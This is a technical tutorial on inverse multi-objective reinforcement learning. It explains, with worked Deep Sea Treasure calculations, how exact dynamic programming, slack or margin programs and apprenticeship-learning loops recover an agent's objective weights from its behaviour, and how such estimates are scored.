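# Recovering an agent's objective weights from its behaviour: inverse multi-objective reinforcement learning

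## What is inferred, from what data, and how an answer is checked

Inverse multi-objective reinforcement learning estimates, from an agent's behaviour, the relative weights the agent gives to several known objectives. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards, and the multi-objective kind uses several, such as a positive reward for goods delivered and a negative one for fuel burned. If a delivery robot's objectives are speed and battery life, and it takes the longer, flatter route, an observer can ask what weight on battery life would make that route the best one. Researchers often call this preference inference.

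The practical reason to infer weights from behaviour is that most people can show what they want more easily than they can quantify it. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a portfolio manager who wants profit to count for more than risk but cannot tell whether its weight should be 0.7 or 0.8, when a small error may lead to a very different portfolio. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, and that people are better at choosing among actual alternatives.

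### Rewards with several components

A Markov decision process is the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a rule for where episodes start, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. In the multi-objective version the reward is a vector r with k entries, one per objective, and so is the total that a policy π collects on average:

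V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Return vectors, also called feature expectations, have no natural ranking. One policy may deliver more goods while another burns less fuel, and the model does not specify which is better.

Linear scalarisation scores a policy π by the weighted sum w·V(π), where the weights in w are non-negative and sum to 1. Weighting the total rewards gives the same result as totalling the weighted rewards, so one can apply w to each reward vector as it arrives and solve the resulting single-reward problem with any ordinary planning or learning algorithm. A forward solve is one full run of such an algorithm, from a given w to the best policy for it. Linear scalarisation cannot express some preferences, such as a preference for a balanced mix of objectives.

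Different weights can lead to the same policy. Roijers and colleagues define a convex coverage set as a set of policies that contains a best choice for every possible weight vector w. The weight region of a policy in this set is all the weight vectors for which it is optimal. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) introduced Minecart, a simulated mining task whose objectives are two ores and fuel. The triangle of possible weights falls into seven regions, and in one of them fuel is weighted so heavily that the best plan is to collect nothing. The optimal policy changes only when the weights cross a border between regions, so an observer of optimal behaviour cannot distinguish between weights in the same region.

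### Convex Deep Sea Treasure

The smallest useful example has two objectives. Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark proposed by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, is a grid in which a submarine starts in the top left corner and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Ten cells on the sea floor hold treasure, and the farther ones hold more. Every move earns −1 on the time objective, and reaching a treasure earns its value on the treasure objective and ends the episode. The environment is deterministic. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026), a paper on imitating demonstrators with several objectives, still uses it as one of its test environments.

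The variant that matters here comes from Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, who changed the treasure values and left the map alone. They use no discounting (γ = 1), so a trip's return vector is simply its treasure and minus its number of steps. Let x be the weight on treasure, which leaves 1 − x for time. The ten efficient trips, with the range of x for which each is best, are these:

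| Treasure | Steps | Best when x lies between | In decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 2/35 | 0 – 0.057 |
| 34 | 3 | 2/35 and 1/13 | 0.057 – 0.077 |
| 58 | 5 | 1/13 and 1/11 | 0.077 – 0.091 |
| 78 | 7 | 1/11 and 1/9 | 0.091 – 0.111 |
| 86 | 8 | 1/9 and 1/7 | 0.111 – 0.143 |
| 92 | 9 | 1/7 and 1/6 | 0.143 – 0.167 |
| 112 | 13 | 1/6 and 1/5 | 0.167 – 0.200 |
| 116 | 14 | 1/5 and 1/3 | 0.200 – 0.333 |
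| 122 | 17 | 1/3 and 1/2 | 0.333 – 0.500 |
| 124 | 19 | 1/2 and 1 | 0.500 – 1 |

Mannion and colleagues list the treasures and steps, and the ranges follow from them by arithmetic. The trip to 112, for example, has a weighted value of 112x − 13(1 − x), or 125x − 13. The next shorter trip, to 92, is worth 101x − 9, so the trip to 112 is at least as good when 24x ≥ 4, or x ≥ 1/6. The next longer trip, to 116, is worth 130x − 14, so the trip to 112 is at least as good when 5x ≤ 1, or x ≤ 1/5. The other seven trips impose weaker conditions; the comparison with the trip to 124, for instance, requires only x ≤ 1/3. Checking the two neighbours is enough because the treasure gained per additional step falls with each move to the next longer trip, from 16.5 units to 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 and finally 1.

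The same result is easier to understand as an exchange rate between steps and treasure. A submarine that sails to the treasure worth 112 has accepted four extra steps for 20 more units of treasure and turned down one further step for another 4. It therefore values a step at between 4 and 5 units. An observer can't narrow that range further from an optimal trip to this treasure.

An experiment by Mannion and colleagues supports the table. They trained a standard learning algorithm with 100 treasure weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it found all ten trips. The narrowest region, for the trip to 58, is 0.014 wide, so a grid with a spacing of about 0.010 should land in every region. On the original treasure values (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74, 124), the same procedure found only the nearest and farthest treasures. With these values, the trip to 74 beats the trip to 1 only if x is above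 0.18, and beats the trip to 124 only if x is below 0.04, so its weight region is empty. A demonstrator who went for 74 on that map would be choosing sensibly, since no other trip is better on both counts, but no weight vector could explain the choice. Work on inferring weights therefore favours the convex variant.

Three conventions can shift these ranges without any change in behaviour. The first is the set of treasure values. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) notes that they vary between publications, and *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a different convex set, running from 0.7 to 23.7, under which a trip to the same seventh treasure implies a weight between 0.53 and 0.59. The second is the choice of units. If one divides treasure by 124 and steps by 19 so that both objectives top out at 1, the trip to 112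 implies a weight between 0.57 and 0.62, so a weight of 0.18 on treasure does not mean that treasure matters little. The third is discounting, which is the easiest to overlook. With γ = 0.99 the range for 112 moves to roughly 0.200 to 0.258, which does not overlap with the undiscounted range, so an analyst who assumes the wrong γ can infer the wrong weights even from perfect data. The trip to 124 also drops out of the convex coverage set, because the discounted treasure no longer makes up for the two extra steps.

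### How this differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

The inverse problem is to find the weights w for which some recorded behaviour is optimal or close to it, given the decision process and its k known objectives. Since the weights sum to 1, only k − 1 numbers are unknown. Convex Deep Sea Treasure has one unknown and Minecart has two.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is given the behaviour but not the objectives, so it must infer the reward function itself. On the treasure map, with about 50 cells to move from and four actions in each, an unrestricted reward table has about 200 entries. Many tables explain the same behaviour equally well, including one filled with zeros, under which every policy is optimal. More data alone does not resolve this, because adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, for any function Φ over states, leaves the set of optimal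 policies unchanged. This is known as potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues such invariances and shows that different kinds of data remove different parts of the ambiguity.

Fixing the objectives in advance removes nearly all of that freedom, but this works only if the list of objectives is right. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 rules out the zero table, and forbidding extra reward terms rules out shaping. The only remaining ambiguity is the width of the weight region. If the submarine's pilot also dislikes deep water, an algorithm that models only treasure and time will attribute the short trips to impatience and overestimate the weight on time.

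The name "multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning" also covers a harder problem, in which both the objectives and their weights are unknown. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) try to learn the reward vector from people's noisy comparisons between pairs of trajectories or policies.

For the easier version, Lu and colleagues assume that the demonstrator acts optimally or nearly so, and that its preferences alone determine the rewards it collects on average. Both assumptions matter. For example, a trip to 112 that takes 15 steps instead of 13 is not optimal for any weight vector, so the inverse problem has no solution if it requires exact optimality, although an observer would reasonably guess that the pilot wanted 112 and took a wrong turn.

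### What the observer gets to see

The smallest record is a single trajectory, which consists of the states, actions and rewards of one episode. On the treasure map, this is enough to find a range of weights in the table. If the demonstrator makes no mistakes and nothing is random, more trips to the same treasure add no information.

More trajectories help when chance plays a part. In Traffic, another environment in which Lu and colleagues test their method, an agent fetches items across a road while cars move at random. One episode's rewards are therefore a poor estimate of the return vector, and averaging over episodes gives a better one. Repetition also helps when the demonstrator's choices vary. Suppose a log contains some trips to 92 and some to 112. A perfect demonstrator would alternate only if the two trips were exactly equal in value, which would mean x is 1/6. A careless demonstrator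 could produce the same log with x somewhat above or below 1/6. Both explanations fit the log, so the analyst has to assume a model of how mistakes happen. Most such models include an inverse temperature β, which measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At zero it chooses at random, and at infinity it never errs.

Averaging can also lose information. If a log is split evenly between the trips to 1 and to 124, its average is 62.5 units of treasure in 10 steps. The single trip to 92 is better on both counts, so anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the demonstrator was incompetent.

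An alternative is to count the cells the agent visits instead of recording the rewards it collects. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in a journal paper under the same title, compared the two summaries as inputs to the same estimator, over five runs each. Return vectors gave better estimates on the treasure map, cell counts did better in Traffic, and the two performed about equally well in a third environment, Item Gathering. They suggest that in a random environment the same preferences can yield quite different rewards from one episode to the next, while the route stays more stable. This explanation is plausible, but three environments are limited evidence for it.

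Some observers have the demonstrator's action probabilities, either read from a program or estimated from enough data. For a noisy demonstrator, these probabilities carry more information than a list of choices. Turning towards 112 nine times in ten suggests a clearer advantage over 92 than doing so six times in ten, and this can narrow x down within a region, provided the noise shrinks as the stakes grow.

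Access to the policy itself gives the most information, because an observer can then place the agent in situations it would never reach on its own. If a submarine takes the treasure of 1 from the usual start, its treasure weight x could be anywhere from 0 to 0.057. The observer can instead start it in the top right corner, where the treasures of 92, 116 and 124 are 8, 9 and 10 steps away. From there, an optimal agent heads for 92 if x is below 0.04 and for 116 if x is between 0.04 and 0.11, so seeing the submarine head for 116 narrows its weight to between 0.04 and 0.057. This works only if training covered that corner, since a policy's choices in unfamiliar states may not reflect any preference.

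### Scoring an estimate

When the demonstrator is a program, the experimenter knows the true weights and can compare an estimate with them. One measure is mean squared error, the average squared difference between true and estimated entries. Lu and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which treats both weight vectors as probability distributions and sums wᵢ·log(wᵢ/ŵᵢ), where ŵ is the estimate. KL divergence needs non-negative weights that sum to 1, so it can't be used when a weight is negative, such as the one a competitive agent in Item Gathering places on its rival's success. It also becomes infinite if the estimate gives zero weight to an objective whose true weight is positive.

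Both measures look at the numbers and ignore what the numbers make an agent do. Three estimates on the treasure map show how far apart the two can be:

| True x | Estimated x | Trip under true / estimated x | Squared error | KL divergence | Utility lost | Squared return gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.199 | 0.201 | 112 / 116 | 0.000004 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 17 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 124 / 124 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
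| 0.10 | 0.25 | 78 / 116 | 0.0225 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 1,493 |

In the top row, an error of 0.002 changes the trip because the border at 1/5 lies between the two values. The trip in the middle row stays the same despite an error of 0.4, because the region for 124 covers half of all possible weights. The middle estimate is the only one of the three that reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, although it has by far the largest squared error.

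For this reason, where the regions are known, Lu and colleagues (2024) count an estimate as correct if it falls in the same region as the true weight. They average accuracy over a grid of weights 0.01 apart, whereas Lu and colleagues (2023) average it over the ten trips. Accuracy depends on which cases are averaged, so figures from the two schemes are not comparable. For example, an estimator that ignored its input and always returned 0.75 would be right about half the time on the grid and one time in ten on the trips.

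In larger environments nobody knows the regions, so the estimated weights have to be judged by the behaviour they produce. One measure is the squared difference between the demonstrator's return vector and that of the best policy for the estimated weights. Another is the utility gap, which is the weighted value lost by acting on the estimate. This gap must be calculated using the true weights for both policies. If each policy were scored with its own weights, the harmless estimate in the middle row would have a gap of 57.

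At a border, the return gap jumps, from 0 to 17 in the top row, while the utility loss stays close to zero, because two policies are by definition equally good there. To see this in general, let V be the return vector of the best policy for the true w, and V̂ that of the best policy for ŵ. Since V̂ is best under ŵ, ŵ·(V − V̂) cannot be positive, so the loss w·(V − V̂) is at most (w − ŵ)·(V − V̂). A small error in the weights can therefore change the policy completely and still reduce the demonstrator's utility very little. The return gap or the region is more useful for predicting what the agent will do next, while the utility loss is more useful for building an assistant that acts on the agent's behalf.

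Comparing imperfect demonstrations requires some tolerance. Lu and colleagues (2024) call two policies δ-equivalent if their demonstrations differ by no more than a threshold δ, which must be small enough to distinguish policies from different regions. On the treasure map, the two treasures with the closest returns are 122 and 124, with a squared gap of 8. A threshold just under 8 allows two wasted steps on the way to a treasure (a squared gap of 4) but not three (a squared gap of 9).

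All the behavioural scores depend on the environment in which they are computed. Suppose a new map offers 10 units of treasure five steps away or 12 units eight steps away. The preferred option changes at x = 0.6, so the true weight of 0.55 and the estimate of 0.95, indistinguishable before, now lead to different treasures. Squared error therefore becomes somewhat more useful if the weights are meant to be used in other environments. But it requires a true w for comparison, as do the KL divergence and the utility gap. No such vector is on record for a human demonstrator, so the observer can only compare returns or predict choices that the estimator has not yet seen.

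## Exact weight ranges by dynamic programming

The weight ranges for Convex Deep Sea Treasure came from comparing complete trips, which is practical when only ten of them matter. But the map has about 50 cells with four actions each, so there are around 4⁵⁰ policies that pick one action per cell. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by working backwards from the end of an episode and turning each observed action into a separate condition on the weights.

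### From optimal actions to inequalities

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. By its test, a policy is optimal if changing a single action, in any state, and then following the policy again never raises the value.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for known objectives. Let μ(s, a) be the average return vector from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value of that choice is w·μ(s, a), so the policy is optimal exactly when

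w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that the policy takes there and every alternative b. Each inequality cuts the space of weights along a flat boundary and keeps one side. Whatever survives all the cuts is the policy's weight region. On the treasure map this means about 150 inequalities, three for each cell. If every inequality is strict, the policy is the only optimal one, as *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows for episodes of fixed length.

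A demonstration usually covers only some of the states, so it gives fewer cuts than the whole policy. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells, some white and one grey. A route that avoided the grey cell showed that grey was no better than white, but the two could still have been equally bad. A route from the top right cell would have given the same region as the complete policy.

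The inequalities are also hard to apply to a log, because computing μ(s, b) requires knowing what the agent would have done after b, the action it did not take, and a log does not contain that. The natural substitute is the best continuation after b, but which one is best depends on the unknown weights w.

### Convex hull value iteration

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, remove this difficulty by computing the best continuations for all weight vectors at once. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and action, and repeatedly replaces it with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, stores a set of return vectors instead:

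Q(s, a) ← E[r(s, a) + γ · hull(Q(s′, a₁) ∪ Q(s′, a₂) ∪ …)]

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and the union is over all actions available in s′. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. The algorithm keeps only the hull's corners, because a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner.

Barrett and Narayanan assume a discount factor below 1, but *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that their algorithm also works for episodes of limited length if one computes a separate set for each time step. Nineteen rounds are enough for the starting cell of the undiscounted treasure map, since the longest efficient trip takes 19 steps.

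The cell directly above the treasure worth 116 is a good place to follow the calculation. With returns written as (treasure, −steps), moving down gives (116, −1), while moving right opens the way to (122, −4) and (124, −6). Moving left or up leads to nothing better. The algorithm passes these three vectors to the neighbouring cell on the left, which lies directly above the treasure worth 112, and adds one step to each. That cell then has these sets:

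| Move | Stored return vectors | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|
| Down | (112, −1) | x ≤ 1/5 |
| Right | (116, −2), (122, −5), (124, −7) | x ≥ 1/5 |
| Up | (112, −3), (116, −4), (122, −7), (124, −9) | x = 1 only |

Pruning the union leaves the four vectors in the first two rows. Those in the third row correspond to reaching the same treasures two steps later, so they can tie with the others only when time has no weight.

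The hull also removes vectors that are not optimal under any weights, like the trip to 74 on the original treasure map. In Barrett and Narayanan's example, a guinea pig runs a maze to one of four stashes, which hold hay and carrot in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). The algorithm drops (0.7, 0.4), because an animal that values hay enough to prefer (0.7, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6) would do better with pure hay.

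When chance affects the next state, the algorithm computes the expectation by scaling each possible next state's set by that state's probability, adding every vector in one set to every vector in the other, and pruning the result. Suppose a current carries the submarine to either of the two cells just described with equal probability. The cells hold four and three vectors, which make twelve combinations, but only four survive pruning. One discarded combination heads for 122 from one cell and for 116 from the other, which would require x to be both above and below 1/3. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) proves that return vectors chosen separately for each starting state may not match any single policy. Using the same w in every state avoids this problem.

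The correctness proof fixes an arbitrary w and takes the largest weighted sum on both sides of the update. Pruning does not change this maximum, and the maximum of a sum of independently chosen vectors is the sum of their separate maxima. The update therefore reduces to ordinary value iteration for that w, so the algorithm gives the right values for every w and converges for each as fast as a separate run of value iteration would.

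The computation required rises steeply with the number of objectives. Barrett and Narayanan estimate that with k objectives and n vectors per set, the method takes up to n raised to the power 2⌊k/2⌋ times as much computation as ordinary value iteration, where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. With ten vectors per set, this factor is 10,000 for four objectives and a million for six. Faster methods exist for two and three objectives. The number of vectors is hard to predict, and in the worst case every policy is optimal for some w. In their test, where an agent gathered two resources and risked attack by enemies, only six policies were optimal for non-negative weights.

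Some variants need less computation. Roijers and colleagues describe one by Lizotte and colleagues for episodes of fixed length, which was first limited to two objectives and later extended to any number. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy (2016), in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, consider the full set impractical to compute and instead compute a smaller one that contains a close substitute for every vector it omits. This approximation is reasonable for planning but riskier for inference. If the weighted value of the trip to 116 were off by 0.1, the border at 1/5 would move by 0.02, which is more than half the width of the region for 112.

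### Running the algorithm in reverse

To infer weights, the observer looks up the stored sets for each state the agent visited, finds the weights for which the chosen action was at least as good as the others, and intersects the results. Barrett and Narayanan describe this idea in one paragraph, as a possible extension of their method. They assume that the agent acts optimally for its weights. They provide no separate algorithm, no experiment and no way to handle the agent's mistakes.

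The idea works on clean data in the treasure map example. Suppose the submarine sails right along the surface for six cells and then straight down to the treasure worth 112. The six moves right pass up the treasures worth 1, 34, 58, 78, 86 and 92 in turn, so they require x to be at least 2/35, 1/13, 1/11, 1/9, 1/7 and 1/6. The next six moves, all down, add no lower bound above 1/11. The last move passes up the treasure worth 116 and requires x to be at most 1/5. The intersection is [1/6, 1/5], the same range as before. Only two of the 39 comparisons (13 moves with three alternatives each) set its limits. In larger problems, Brown and Niekum use linear programming to discard the redundant comparisons.

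A single action can be consistent with two separate ranges. If one corridor of the guinea pig's maze led to both pure stashes and another to the mixed stash (0.6, 0.6), an animal that took the first corridor would have a hay weight either above 0.6 or below 0.4. Its next turn would show which. If the environment involves chance, the log may never include that turn, so a program that stores only one interval per action could discard the true weights.

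The observer also has to keep every optimal action for each weight vector, not just one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that a convex coverage set can be much smaller than the set of all policies that are optimal for some weights. A planner can ignore the other optimal policies, but an observer who did so might store only a route to 112 that runs along the surface and then mistake an equally short diagonal route for an error.

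### When no weights fit

Intersecting the ranges fails if the record contains a contradiction. If the same submarine makes a second trip, to the treasure worth 34, that trip requires x to lie in [2/35, 1/13], which does not overlap with the first trip's range of [1/6, 1/5]. The first trip implies that a step is worth 4 to 5 units of treasure, while the second implies that it is worth 12 to 16.5.

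Even considered alone, the trip to 112 that takes 15 steps instead of 13 is not optimal for any single value of x. For example, if the submarine wastes the two steps by moving up and back down just above the treasure, the move up is optimal only if x = 1, but the final move requires x ≤ 1/5.

The usual repair is to measure how far each trip falls short of the best one and to tolerate some shortfall. Let Vᵢ be the return vector of observed trip i, and Vⱼ that of any alternative. A slack variable ξᵢ, a non-negative number, loosens the condition to

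w·Vⱼ − w·Vᵢ ≤ ξᵢ for every alternative j

and a linear program finds the w that makes the sum of the slacks as small as possible. This minimises the total violation.

Another option is to fix the tolerance in advance. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) let each demonstrator be suboptimal by up to ε and intersect the resulting sets. They avoid listing the alternatives by using a linear program with one extra unknown v(s) per state, which must be at least r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every action. Any v that meets this condition is at least as high as the optimal value, so it is enough to require v at the start to exceed the demonstrator's value by at most ε (up to a scaling factor). They infer whole reward tables, but replacing the table with a weighted sum of known objectives keeps every constraint linear.

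Maximum-margin programs instead pick one answer when many fit. Ng and Russell propose choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from the others. For whole trips, this means finding the w with the largest margin m such that w·Vᵢ − w·Vⱼ ≥ m for every alternative j. If m may be negative, the program also returns an answer for contradictory data. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a version that replaces the hard constraints with a penalty, in case no reward makes the observed policy optimal.

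Applied to whole trips on the treasure map, the methods return these values of x:

| Method | One clean trip to 112 | Trips to 112 and 34 | Trip to 112 in 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact intersection | 0.167 – 0.200 | empty | empty |
| Allowance of 2 per trip | 0.100 – 0.429 | 0.100 – 0.123 | 0.154 – 0.333 |
| Least total violation | 0.167 – 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.200 |
| Largest margin | 0.172 | 0.114 | 0.200 |

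For the two conflicting trips, the total violation is smallest at x = 1/11, where the best destinations are 58 and 78. The largest margin is at x = 5/44, where the best destination is 86. Both weights are compromises that predict neither recorded trip. If the log held ten trips to 112 and one to 34, the total violation would be smallest at 1/6, on the edge of the region for 112. The largest margin would still be at 5/44, because it depends only on the worst-fitting trip, however rare that trip is. Minimizing the total violation is therefore better for a record with a few odd episodes, although neither method can distinguish an odd episode from a change in the agent's preferences.

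The wasteful trip biases the estimate of x. Between 1/6 and 1/5, its shortfall is 2(1 − x), the two lost steps multiplied by the weight on time. The program reduces this shortfall by lowering the weight on time, which moves x up to the border at 1/5 and in effect treats a navigation error as weak evidence that the pilot doesn't mind delay.

With a fixed allowance the answer is still a range, but someone has to choose the allowance. At 1.5 the range for the wasteful trip is empty, because the smallest possible shortfall is 1.6. At 1.61 the range runs from 0.195 to 0.203, which is narrower than the range from a perfect trip and excludes a pilot whose true x is 0.17. A narrow range can therefore mean that the allowance is too small. Kim and colleagues assume in their guarantees that the declared allowances do not rule out the true reward. When the right allowances are unknown, they suggest starting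 with large ones and reducing them while checking performance on held-out data. Bayesian methods instead assign probabilities to mistakes, which requires a model of how mistakes arise.

Intersecting several flawed demonstrations can work well if suitable allowances are made for the flaws. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They scored behaviour by the inferred reward and measured the gap between the best possible score and the score of the truly optimal behaviour. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043. It stayed near 0.55 for a maximum-entropy estimator, a probabilistic method that fitted one reward to the pooled data. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the demonstrators differed in exactly the way that an intersection can exploit.

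### Why the answer is a region, and what a single point adds

Even perfect data leave a region of possible weights, and picking one point inside it adds an assumption that the behaviour doesn't support. For the clean trip to 112, the midpoint of the range is x = 0.183, while the midpoint of the exchange rate, 4.5 units per step, gives x = 0.182. The margin is largest at x = 0.172, but choosing that point assumes that the pilot was not close to indifferent between destinations.

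Kim and colleagues select the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline, such as random behaviour, by the widest margin. When the objectives are known, this margin is linear in w, so its maximum lies at a corner of the region. On the treasure map, the corners are the ends of the range, where two trips tie. Kim and colleagues also describe extra constraints that can move the choice away from these ends.

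Brown and Niekum prove that using any weight vector in the policy's region causes the demonstrator no loss in the original environment, provided that the resulting reward is not the same in every state. The choice can matter on a new map. Suppose a detour there offers 23 more units of treasure for five more steps, or 4.6 per step. The detour is not worth taking under the margin estimate, which values a step at 4.8 units, but it is under the midpoint estimate, which values a step at about 4.5. The pilot's trip to 112 supports neither decision. An observer who keeps the whole region can see that 4.6 falls in the range that the trip leaves undecided.

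With more than two objectives, the size of a region can be a misleading measure of how uncertain the weights still are. If a demonstrator takes two equally good actions in the same state on different occasions, the two inequalities combine into an equation. With two objectives this fixes x, but with three it leaves a line of possible weights, which has zero area. Brown and Niekum found this problem in a method by Cakmak and Lopes that chooses demonstrations to shrink the region's estimated volume. The method can stop when that volume reaches zero, even though a line of weights is still possible.

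Their alternative selects demonstrations that together impose every cut that the complete policy does. In 20 random grids with eight features, it chose about 17 state–action pairs on average and took about a second. A learner given those pairs took the wrong action in 0.7% of states. The volume method, at its most precise setting, stopped after about 8 pairs and took almost three hours, and its learner took the wrong action in 19% of states. These figures apply to a teacher who knows the optimal policy and makes no errors, and an outside observer can't count on that.

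If the agent can answer questions, the observer can use the answers to narrow the region. Alizadeh and colleagues compare pairs of return vectors and ask the user about a pair only when some weights in the current region favour one vector and some favour the other. Their program chooses the next question by drawing 1,000 random weight vectors from the region and picking the pair of return vectors that divides them most evenly. For the pilot with x between 1/6 and 1/5, one such question would be whether 4.5 more units of treasure are worth an extra step.

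## Matching the demonstrator's average returns

Dynamic programming gives exact weight ranges, but only where a computer can store a set of return vectors for every state. Return matching looks for a policy with the same average return vector, D, as the demonstrator, and the only tool it needs is a forward solver that works for any given w.

### The apprenticeship loop

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, devised the approach for tasks such as driving. Apprenticeship learning, as they call it, runs in a loop:

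1. Pick any policy and compute its return vector.
2. Find the weights w under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. If even this margin is no larger than a tolerance ε, stop.
3. Do a forward solve for w, compute the new policy's return vector and go back to step 2.

The maximum-margin programs for whole trips compare the demonstrator with all the alternatives at once. This loop instead finds alternatives as it runs, and each one requires a forward solve.

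Matching returns is enough to match performance. The apprentice's and demonstrator's weighted returns differ by w·(V − D), and if the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, this difference cannot exceed the straight-line distance between V and D. An apprentice whose returns lie within ε of the demonstrator's therefore performs within ε of the demonstrator, whatever the true w is.

Step 2 requires a quadratic program. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which keeps a single point M, a blend of the return vectors found so far. It sets

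w = D − M

and, when the forward solve returns V, moves M to the point on the line through M and V that is closest to D. On the treasure map, suppose that the demonstrator sails to 112 in 13 steps and the learner starts with the trip to 124 in 19. The learner collects 12 units too many and takes 6 steps too long, so the first w is (−12, 6). The run continues like this, with x obtained by dividing the weights by their sum:

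| Forward solve | w (treasure, time) | x | Best trip | Distance from M to D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−12.00, 6.00) | negative | 1 | 4.20 |
| 2 | (0.61, 4.15) | 0.128 | 86 | 4.11 |
| 3 | (1.40, 3.87) | 0.265 | 116 | 2.76 |
| 4 | (−1.30, 2.44) | negative | 1 | 2.25 |
| 5 | (0.29, 2.23) | 0.114 | 86 | 2.23 |
| 6 | (0.60, 2.15) | 0.220 | 116 | 1.94 |
| 7 | (−0.47, 1.88) | negative | 1 | 1.81 |
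| 8 | (0.22, 1.79) | 0.111 | 78 | 1.80 |
| 9 | (0.40, 1.75) | 0.187 | 112 | 0 |

The distance shrinks at every step, while the weights swing back and forth. In three of the nine solves, the weights penalise treasure, which no sensible pilot would do. If the method starts from the trip to 1 instead, the first w is (111, −12), which rewards delay. Without discounting, a submarine can then raise its score without limit by never stopping, so no best policy exists. Abbeel and Ng rule this out by assuming γ is below 1, but an observer who knows that delay is undesirable can also forbid negative weights.

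### What the guarantee covers

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of forward solves that grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of objectives, and to 1/ε². Each version outputs a set of policies, and the user can either choose one by hand or mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. The mixture's average return vector lies within ε of the demonstrator's.

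None of this guarantees that w is accurate, and Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. On the treasure map, an apprentice that sails to the treasure worth 116 five times in six, and otherwise to the one worth 92, collects 112 units in 13.17 steps on average. Under any allowed weights, it does at most 0.17 worse than the demonstrator. With a tolerance of 0.2, the maximum-margin version would stop as soon as it had found these two trips. But one trip comes from weights below 1/6 and the other from weights above 1/5, so the loop could finish without ever trying a correct weight. Other mixtures of trips can match the same average, and maximum-entropy methods add a rule for choosing among them.

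Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment has the same weakness. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. After 30 iterations per style, they picked a policy for each by inspection, and each one resembled its demonstration. Most of the weights behind these policies look sensible. For example, the weight on collisions is −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the style in which the driver tried to hit other cars.

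The weights for a driver who stayed in the middle lane throughout are harder to believe. They are −0.51 for the right lane, −0.28 for the left lane and between −0.01 and −0.02 for leaving the road on either side. Taken literally, they mean that this driver would rather leave the road than change lanes. Two minutes of driving in the middle lane provide no evidence of that preference, and the learned policy stays in the middle lane whether or not the driver has it.

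### The multiplicative-weights update

Three years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a game. One player chooses a policy, or a mixture of policies, to beat the demonstrator by as much as possible. The other chooses w, with non-negative entries that sum to 1, to make that lead as small as possible. Their algorithm, multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning (MWAL), starts with equal weights and does a forward solve. It then updates the weight on each objective i by

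wᵢ ← wᵢ · b^Gᵢ, where b = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / N))

and divides all the weights by their sum. N is the number of forward solves planned, and Gᵢ is a rescaled version of the gap Vᵢ − Dᵢ between the learner's and the demonstrator's returns on objective i. Since b is below 1, a larger gap means a larger cut. If the learner brings home more treasure than the pilot did, treasure probably counted for too much, and its weight falls relative to the weight on time.

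The first example update uses the plain gaps, with k = 2 and N = 100, so b is 0.895. Suppose x is 0.4, and the learner sails to the treasure worth 122 in 17 steps, while the demonstrator sails to the one worth 112 in 13. The gaps are +10 on treasure and −4 on time. The treasure weight becomes 0.4 × 0.895¹⁰ = 0.131, and the time weight becomes 0.6 × 0.895⁻⁴ = 0.937. Dividing the new treasure weight by the sum of the two gives x = 0.123.

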